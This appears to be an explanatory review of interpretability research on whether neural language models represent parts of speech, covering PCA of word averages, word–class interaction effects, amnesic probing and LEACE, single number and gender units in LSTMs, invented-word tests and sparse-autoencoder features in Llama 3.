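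A stronger effect in the language generally led to a larger one in the hidden layer, and wider layers represented more of the interaction. But some networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with 0, developed an interaction even when the language had none. This interaction was small, with a median share of 0.56% at the widest layer, but statistically detectable in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Networks with only linear units can't produce such an interaction.

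A nonlinear function can create an interaction between word and class even when their contributions are simply added. Suppose a word and a class each contribute 1 or −1 to a unit. The four possible sums are 2, 0, 0 and −2, which a ReLU turns into 2, 0, 0 and 0. Splitting these four outputs into parts for the word, the class and their interaction gives three equal shares. The σ and tanh functions in an LSTM are also nonlinear, so u would probably contain some interaction even if English grammar didn't require any.

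### Six transformers

The main experiment used six trained transformers. Three were Pythia models, trained on about 300 billion tokens. The other three were OPT-BabyLM models, trained repeatedly on a corpus of about 100 million words of the kind available to children. Houghton and colleagues ran all six on 41,095 English sentences with part-of-speech tags, and selected 78 word forms that occurred at least ten times as a noun and ten times as a verb, counting "walk" and "walking" separately.

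These are the results for the last layer:

| Model | Word effect | Class effect | Interaction | Part of the interaction in word and class directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM 125M | 83.2% | 6.9% | 9.9% | 17.8% |
| BabyLM 350M | 81.0% | 6.4% | 12.6% | 16.6% |
| BabyLM 1.3B | 84.3% | 4.9% | 10.8% | 10.6% |
| Pythia 160M | 68.8% | 7.7% | 23.5% | 23.1% |
| Pythia 410M | 65.6% | 9.5% | 24.8% | 23.9% |
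| Pythia 1.4B | 67.0% | 8.4% | 24.6% | 20.9% |

The word effect is by far the largest, and the interaction is larger than the class effect in every model. Much of what changes when "walk" goes from noun to verb is therefore specific to "walk". When the researchers compared nouns as subjects and as objects, the interaction was only 4.5% to 9.4%, which suggests that part of speech depends more on the individual word than grammatical role does.

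The first three shares leave out variation between sentences. If we include it, the class effect accounts for only 1.5% to 3.1% of the variation between occurrences, and the interaction for 3.2% to 7.6%. The particular context accounts for 56% to 72%.

The interaction grows from below 1% at the embedding layer, where the model has not yet combined the word with its context, to the values in the table by the last layer.

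The word and class effects hardly overlap. Less than 1% of the word effect lies along the class direction, so removing that direction would leave the rest of the word's information almost intact. The interaction overlaps much more, as the last column shows, while random directions would overlap by only about 2% to 6%.

Houghton and colleagues also tested whether the vectors still indicate a word's class without the shared class direction. After removing that direction, they trained a separate probe for each word to distinguish its noun uses from its verb uses. The probes averaged 90% accuracy for the largest BabyLM model and 94% for the largest Pythia model, compared with 50% for guessing. These results are weak evidence about the interaction itself because the probes used vectors from single occurrences, which can also hold traces of a preceding "the" or "to".

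To deal with that problem more directly, the researchers also predicted the interaction from the model's vector for the preceding word, which explained only 11% to 21% of it. But they measured only trained transformers, so it isn't clear how much interaction random weights would produce.

### What one average per word merges

In these terms, if a word is a verb in a share q of its occurrences, its re-PCA average is

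μ + α(word) + (1 − q) [β(noun) + γ(word, noun)] + q [β(verb) + γ(word, verb)]

In the worked example, "walk" with q = 0.4 has an average of (0.4, 4, −0.2). "Offer" is a verb in 26% of its occurrences in the Treebank, and its average is (0.52, 0, 0.48). The first number is the position along the class direction, where the class means are −1 for nouns and 3 for verbs. "Offer" is slightly closer to the verbs than "walk" is, even though it is a noun more often than "walk" is. The interaction causes this, and it makes a word's position between the two groups an unreliable guide to how often the word is a verb.

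The effects can't be separated for a word that is used as only one part of speech. "Llama" is always a noun, so its average contains its word effect, the noun effect and their interaction, with no verb uses for comparison. If nouns and verbs also tend to differ in meaning or frequency, those differences add to the verb–noun split in re-PCA. Houghton and colleagues avoid this by comparing the same words as nouns and as verbs.

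Their small class effect doesn't contradict the 2020 result, because the word effects of 78 words can spread over 77 directions, while the difference between two classes lies along one. In the largest BabyLM model, the word effect averages about a 1.1% share per direction, compared with 4.9% for the class effect. So the class direction could still be among the leading components, although some word directions will be well above the average.

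A useful test would be to compute β from words like "walk" in the 2020 network and measure the angle between β and the first component of re-PCA. A small angle would mean that the component largely reflects what changes when the same word is used as a verb instead of a noun, while a large angle would suggest that it reflects other differences between typical nouns and typical verbs.

### Averages for each use, or no averages

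The most direct remedy is to compute a separate average for each part of speech a word can have. Li and colleagues did this with BERT and other models, using tags to separate each word's noun and verb occurrences. re-PCA could include both averages for "walk", but it would then need the tags to create the data as well as to colour the plot.

Separate averages also make an untrained control more important. Noun uses of "walk" often follow "the" and verb uses often follow "to", so splitting by tag could strengthen the effect that Plate warned about.

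A researcher could avoid labels by first clustering each word's occurrences into groups, but the largest difference between occurrences may not be grammatical. In Elman's network, the occurrences of "boy" grouped largely by whether they came at the start or end of a sentence. In Li and colleagues' PCA plots of BERT vectors, the noun and verb uses of "ring" were mostly separate, but those of "work" overlapped heavily. The noun and verb meanings of "ring" are unrelated, while those of "work" are similar, so clustering might find differences in meaning more easily than differences in part of speech.

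Another option is to cluster all occurrences together without averaging them first. Because of the large word effect, the clusters may then correspond to words rather than parts of speech. Yatbaz and colleagues reduced this problem by describing each occurrence partly by words that could replace it. In one sentence about a company's board, for example, the most likely substitute for "director" was "chairman". They sampled substitutes with a separate language model, averaged their vectors, joined the average to the word's own vector and ran k-means.

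This system scored slightly lower overall than their earlier one, which gave each word a single tag. But it was up to 70% better on highly ambiguous words and slightly worse on unambiguous ones. An LSTM's output vector just before a word, which it uses to predict that word, could supply similar information. In Aina and colleagues' experiment, the top-layer vectors used to predict a word matched its substitutes (cosine 0.41) better than they matched its own embedding (0.29). However, their model used the words on both sides, while the 2020 network uses only those on the left.

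The model in *Modelling the Lexicon in Unsupervised Part of Speech Induction* (Dubbin and Blunsom, 2014) learns which set of tags each word can have, then assigns one tag from that set at each occurrence. This suits English because many words share the same set of tags. The 49,206 words in the Wall Street Journal corpus have only 343 different sets. Without spelling information, the model's many-to-one accuracy was 71.1%, compared with 75.6% for a similar model that allowed only one tag per word. With spelling information, both reached 77.5%.

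## Whether the model has grammatical categories and uses them

The statement that a network has learned parts of speech can mean at least four different things:

| Claim | Usual test |
|---|---|
| POS is readable: someone can recover a word's class from its vector | train a probe, or colour a plot by tag |
| POS is prominent: few other differences between the vectors are larger | PCA |
| POS is used: the network's predictions depend on it | remove the information and measure the predictions |
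| POS extends to new words: the network treats an invented noun like other nouns | give the network an invented word |

re-PCA bears on whether POS is readable and prominent. If the first component separates verbs from nouns, one can read a word's class from a single number, and no other direction varies more across the word averages. This is not direct evidence about predictions or new words. Even the prominence holds only for the averages, because the variation within each word may be much larger.

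### A large component can have no effect on predictions

The network computes its next-word probabilities as softmax(W h + b). Moving h a distance s along a direction a adds s W a to the scores. If every word's score rises by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "eats" and "llama", and h varies along two directions:

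| Direction | Size of a typical step | Change in the scores of "eats" and "llama" | Odds of "eats" against "llama" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +6 and +6 | unchanged |
| B | 0.1 | +3 and −3 | about 400 times higher |

PCA would rank A far above B, although only B affects the predictions. The vector u has a longer path to the predictions, because it reaches h through the memory and a gate, but PCA on u can also rank a direction that doesn't affect the predictions above one that does.

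*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) found that the final vectors of BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, contain information about phrase boundaries that the final prediction step does not need. A linear probe on these vectors could tell whether a word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. After the researchers removed this information, BERT predicted words with 94.2% accuracy, compared with 94.0% before. Both scores are high because BERT could see the words it was predicting. BERT may still have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer.

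### For and against calling it a category

Linguists define parts of speech largely by the words around them. A network that starts with arbitrary numbers for words and learns to separate verbs from nouns has found the grouping this definition describes. Not every training task produces this grouping. Musil's network for judging film reviews, for example, had no component that tracked part of speech. If an untrained control also showed no split, it would be fair to say that the 2020 network learned to distinguish verbs from nouns.

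The argument against calling this a category is that grammatical categories do more than group known words. In *Testing for Grammatical Category Abstraction in Neural Language Models*, Kim and Smolensky (2021) give the example of someone who hears "I saw a blick" and can immediately say "the blick jumped". The two sentences share only the word "blick", but the listener can form the second because the rule that allows this applies to nouns in general.

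A network could produce the re-PCA plot without anything like this rule. It might store separate statistics for each of several thousand words, and the nouns would still lie near one another because their statistics are similar. A shared noun category would produce the same plot, but the two explanations predict different results when a researcher damages whatever the nouns have in common or adds a noun the network has never seen.

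Even people may not have grammatical categories in the strict sense. The linguist Ben Ambridge argues that speakers generalise from stored examples rather than from abstract classes. The review *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) concludes that language models clearly learn some grammatical abstraction, but that researchers still dispute how much, as they do for humans.

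### Single units that carry number and gender

The best evidence that LSTMs use a grammatical distinction concerns number, the difference between singular nouns (NN) and plural nouns (NNS). In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied a language model trained on Wikipedia, with two LSTM layers of 650 units each, where a unit is one position in a layer's vectors. They held one unit at a time at zero and checked whether the model still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

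Two units, both in the second layer, mattered far more than the rest. Turning off one of them mainly affected sentences with plural subjects, and turning off the other mainly affected those with singular subjects:

| Sentence type | Intact network | Plural unit off | Singular unit off |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy greets | 100% | little change | little change |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
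| the boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2% | 63.7% | little change |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
| the boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2% | little change | 54.0% |

("Little change" means a drop of less than 10%. Guessing would give 50%.)

When the network reads a singular subject, the singular unit's input gate opens and a value enters its memory. When it then reads "cars", the input gate stays nearly closed and the forget gate's value stays near 1, so the stored value stays in memory until the verb. The plural unit does the same for plural subjects.

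u is the input gate multiplied by the candidate value, so u at this position marks singular subjects. Averaging u over all occurrences of "boy" would weaken the mark, because "boy" is often not the subject. One position among 650 also adds little to the total variance. A component plot could therefore miss a unit that the network depends on.

The network did not need either unit to make the verb agree with its subject in "the boy greets". When Lakretz and colleagues excluded both units, a linear classifier could still predict the subject's number from the other units for the next few words, until the second noun interfered. So if turning off one unit had no effect, that would not prove that the network does not use number.

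Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025), in *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, repeated this kind of test on French gender. In "la robe avec le sac est bleue" ("the dress with the bag is blue"), the adjective must be feminine to agree with "robe", although the masculine "sac" is closer. A noun's gender usually can't be inferred from its meaning, so a network has to learn it from the surrounding words, as it does with parts of speech.

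Eight LSTMs trained from different random starting weights all developed specialised units, so these units were not an accident of one training run. Each model had between one and five units whose removal seriously disrupted agreement, with drops of more than 40% in some sentences that had a second noun of the other gender.

Feminine agreement worsened much more than masculine agreement. Sukumaran and colleagues suggest that masculine is the default, so the network can still produce masculine forms when gender information is missing. Nouns or verbs might also be a default, and that class could then look unaffected. A test of the noun–verb component should therefore measure errors in both directions.

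### How to remove a re-PCA direction

Shibata and colleagues report no test of whether the network's predictions depend on their first component. Such a test would resemble turning off a unit, except that a component usually runs across many units. Let a be the component, scaled to length 1, and m the mean of the word averages. At every word, the program would replace u with

u′ = u − (a · (u − m)) a

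For example, if a = (0.6, 0.8), m = (0, 0) and u = (1, 0.5), the word's score on the component is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. Subtracting a gives u′ = (0.4, −0.3), whose score is 0. This edit gives every word the same score on the component and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. The network then adds u′ to its memory and continues.

Any effect of removing the component should appear in the network's predictions of the next word. A verb is likely after "the llamas", while a noun or a word that introduces one is likely after "they eat". If the network uses the component to distinguish these contexts, removing it should make the two predictions more alike. A researcher could measure this by comparing the total probability of verbs and of nouns in each context before and after the removal. These totals would be a more sensitive measure than checking whether the most likely word is correct,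 because a network can miss the exact word and still predict the right class.

Removing a random direction, the usual control, would be too weak here. With 1,000 numbers per vector, the average direction accounts for 0.1% of the variance, while the first component might account for 20 or 30 times as much, so removing the first component disturbs the vectors more, whatever it represents. A better control would be to remove other leading components that do not separate verbs from nouns.

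The LSTM can also bypass the removal, because the forget and output gates both receive the current word's embedding directly, and the embedding may already indicate the word's class. A large drop in prediction quality would therefore be informative, but a small one could mean that the same information reached h by another path.

### Removing POS from transformers

Several groups have run tests of this kind on transformers, using tags to find the directions. Elazar and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict part of speech from BERT's final vectors, removed the directions it used, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until no classifier did better than always guessing the most common tag. In their main test, BERT predicted a hidden word from the words on both sides.

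With 12 broad classes, this procedure removed 240 of the 768 dimensions, enough to damage much else. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test with two methods that remove only 12. The simpler method takes, for each class, the direction from the mean of all other words to the mean of that class. The other, LEACE, removes every linear trace of the tags while changing the vectors as little as possible. These are BERT's accuracies at guessing the hidden word:

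| Method | Directions removed | POS removed | Same number of random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 57.0% | – |
| repeated classifiers (Elazar and colleagues) | 240 | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| class means (Dobrzeniecka and colleagues) | 12 | 48.6% | 56.9% |
| LEACE (Dobrzeniecka and colleagues) | 12 | 50.4% | 56.7% |

BERT does depend on part of speech, but by this measure much less than the original figure suggested. Removing the class means for the 45 finer tags, which distinguish forms such as VB and VBZ, lowered accuracy to 34.2%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 56.7%. So the finer distinctions seem to matter a great deal, although removing more directions may explain some of the larger drop.

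In another control, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct tags back to BERT and retrained its output step. Accuracy for the 12 classes rose to 66.5%, above the original 57.0%. BERT never fully had the true tag of a hidden word, so this control can't show that the procedure removed only POS information.

Accuracy fell mainly on function words. In the original test, it dropped from 82% to 17% for determiners and from 78% to 4% for conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% for nouns and 47% to 35% for verbs. In one case, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate". This makes sense because knowing that a word is a determiner leaves only a few candidates, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found the same pattern, with almost no loss for nouns and verbs, though their percentages for individual classes seem to come from small samples.

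Elazar and colleagues also removed one distinction at a time. Accuracy was 55.8% without the distinction between nouns and all other words, and 55.6% without the one between verbs and all other words. Removing random directions gave 56.1% to 56.5%, so the effect was tiny. This is a reason for caution about re-PCA, whose main finding is a split between verbs and nouns. But the test changed only the last layer, where BERT's prediction is nearly complete, and it counted only exact word matches, so it could have missed a shift in probability from nouns to verbs.

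For models that predict the next word, the main evidence comes from *LEACE* (2023), the paper that introduced the method of that name. It describes how to remove POS from the input to every layer in turn, so that later layers can't rebuild it from linear traces. The loss below is in bits per byte of text, where lower is better:

| Model | Intact | Random directions removed | POS removed | Word frequencies alone |
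|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

The paper presents this as strong evidence that such models rely heavily on POS, and the LLaMA results support that view. But with POS information removed, Pythia 12B predicted worse than a model based only on token frequency. Losing grammatical information alone should not make a model worse than that, so the removal must also have disrupted other computations. The size of the increase is therefore a poor measure of how much a model relies on POS.

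### New words

Elman's "zog" test, in which an invented word replaced "man", is probably weaker evidence than it appears that a recurrent network can extend its categories. The input weights for "zog" were presumably still random, so its place in the tree came from context alone, and Plate's objection to averaging applies.

Elman also did not check whether the network could use the word "zog". Throughout training, the correct value of the output digit for "zog" was 0, so the network had learned to give the word almost no probability in any context. The network might have predicted the right kinds of word after "zog", but Elman does not report those predictions.

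Kim and Smolensky's test avoids both problems. They took two tokens that BERT had never used in training, here called "blick" and "dax", and gave BERT one sentence for each. "A blick needs two people" marks "blick" as a noun, and "she dax at the group" marks "dax" as a verb. They trained only the embeddings of the two tokens.

They then hid a word in new sentences, such as "Keep everyone else company by sitting in the ___", and checked whether BERT gave "blick" a higher probability than "dax". Since they had frozen everything else, a correct answer had to rely on something BERT had already learned about nouns and verbs. BERT chose correctly in 88.1% of the sentences.

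BERT learned much more slowly than a person, though. It needed an average of 51 passes through the two training sentences, at a very high learning rate. Kim and Smolensky point out that BERT's success doesn't prove that it has a noun category. Training might have moved "blick" next to one particular noun, such as "dog", and BERT could then have treated it as a copy of that noun. To rule this out, they propose looking for a whole region of embeddings that works equally well.

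Misra and Kim (2023), in *Abstraction via exemplars*, looked for such regions with PCA. They took 500 known words from each class and placed their embeddings on two principal components. During training on Kim and Smolensky's sentences, the new words moved towards the known words of the right class. Misra and Kim then skipped the training altogether. They picked random points from each class's region on the plane, converted them back into full embeddings, and used these as new words. The table compares the accuracies, where guessing would give 50%:

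| Pair of classes | Trained on one sentence per word | Random points from the regions |
|---|---|---|
| noun–verb | 88.1% | 81% |
| noun–adjective | 83.1% | 80% |
| verb–adjective | 87.3% | 70% |
| noun–adverb | 67.3% | 89% |
| verb–adverb | 78.7% | 87% |
| adjective–adverb | 71.2% | 93% |

The random points did better in all three pairs that included adverbs. BERT evidently had a usable region for adverbs, but training on a single sentence often failed to put the new word there.

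This result comes closest to showing that a PCA plot like the 2020 one can matter for predictions. Two numbers from the plot were enough to make BERT treat an arbitrary vector as a noun or a verb. Many different points worked, which also weakens the idea that BERT only copies individual nouns. Misra and Kim conclude that abstraction can arise from compressed examples, so the two accounts of how people generalise need not conflict. However, they used labels to choose unambiguous words in equal numbers, which makes it easier for PCA to find the classes.

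Later models can learn a word's class from one example. In *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025), Llama 3 8B saw one example sentence for each of two invented words and had to tell them apart in new sentences. It was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Further training on general word learning, without exercises specifically about word classes, improved the score.

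*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V4-Flash on finer classes, including adjectives such as "asleep" that English speakers rarely put before a noun (they say "the llama is asleep" but not "the asleep llama"). The models sorted invented adjectives into restricted and ordinary ones with 90% to 100% accuracy. They also separated invented verbs of giving from invented verbs of carrying without a mistake, in 20 cases of each. Current models can therefore identify the class of a new word when asked. Using the class to predict the next word is a different task, closer to what the 2020 network learned to do.

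A similar test on the 2020 network would take little compute. A researcher could add "blick" to the vocabulary, train only its embedding on "the blick was late", and then compare the network's predictions after "blick" in new sentences with its predictions after ordinary nouns and verbs. The score of "blick" on the first re-PCA component should also move towards the nouns. If the score also moved this way in a network with random weights, the movement would reflect the preceding "the" rather than a learned category.

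### When POS appears during training

In *Understanding Learning Dynamics of Language Models with SVCCA* (2018), Naomi Saphra and Adam Lopez followed an LSTM language model through its training. At each stage, they compared its vectors with those of networks trained to label words with properties such as part of speech or topic, measuring how strongly the main directions in the two sets of vectors correlated. They found that the model learned parts of speech earlier than topic, and that its LSTM layers became more like those of a part-of-speech tagger during training.

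This order fits the idea that the easiest gains in prediction come from the most common neighbouring words, such as "the" and "to", which carry more information about grammar than about topic. It also suggests that a fairly small network could learn to separate verbs from nouns within its 20 passes through the Wall Street Journal text.

Running re-PCA on weights saved throughout training would show when the split becomes the first component, and the weights from before the first step would provide the missing untrained control. A researcher could compare the results with the network's behaviour at the same stages. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable measure for an artificial language with five classes of words. When a word must be followed by a particular class, the measure is the total probability the model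 gives to words in that class. A model that spread its probability evenly over the five classes would score 0.2.

For English, the sum could cover all nouns after "the" or all base-form verbs after "to". If the split in u appeared long after these predictions had become good, the network could not have needed the split to make them. If the split and the good predictions appeared together, the network might be using the split, but some other change in the weights could also have caused both.

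### Groups of features in Llama 3

A larger model may not store each part of speech in one place. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) examined Llama 3 8B with a sparse autoencoder of 131,072 features. They used a varied collection of English texts labeled with 17 part-of-speech tags and recorded the features near the end of the model.

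A probe on these features predicted the tags with 88% accuracy. With random tags, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task, it scored 54%, so memorising words explains only part of the result. A probe on the original vectors from the same layer scored 92%. A probe on the model's input embeddings, which contain no information about context, also scored 88%, so most of the part-of-speech information in the features is already available from the word itself.

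To see how the model organises this information, Bondielli and colleagues ranked the features by how strongly they pointed to each class. They then took the smallest group of top features in which at least one was active on 95% of the class's occurrences. The sizes below follow from the counts and percentages they report:

| Class | Features in its group | Number of classes whose groups are active at an average occurrence |
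|---|---|---|
| nouns | 34 | 2.8 |
| verbs | 52 | 3.1 |
| adjectives | 81 | 3.1 |
| names | 60 | 3.6 |
| determiners | 11 | 2.8 |
| coordinating conjunctions | 4 | 3.7 |

The groups contain 498 features in total, 12% of which belong to more than one class. A classifier using only these 498 features was about as accurate as one using all features, while one using 498 randomly chosen features scored 24%.

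No class has a single feature of its own. The groups also overlap in what activates them, as the last column shows. At a noun, features from the noun group are almost always active, but on average so are features from nearly two other groups. Bondielli and colleagues measure this overlap with a distinctiveness score, which is 1 if only the correct group is active and 0.06 if all groups are equally active. The average score was 0.27.

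Some of the overlap has little to do with grammar. In simple test sentences such as "I see the dog", certain features responded to the first token regardless of its part of speech. With "1." added in front, these features responded to "1" instead of "I". The small groups of features for determiners and conjunctions may also be less abstract than they look. These classes contain few words, so a few features that each respond to one word, such as "the", can cover a whole class.

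Bondielli and colleagues acknowledge that they don't test whether Llama 3 uses these features. They also don't include a version of the model with random weights, which is an important control given Heap and colleagues' results on random transformers.

The 34 noun features, like the narrow clusters in the character-level network, are compatible with a single direction that separates nouns from verbs. Each feature might respond to a different kind of noun while all of them still point partly the same way. One could check this by applying re-PCA to Llama 3's vectors and measuring the angle between the first component and each feature's direction.
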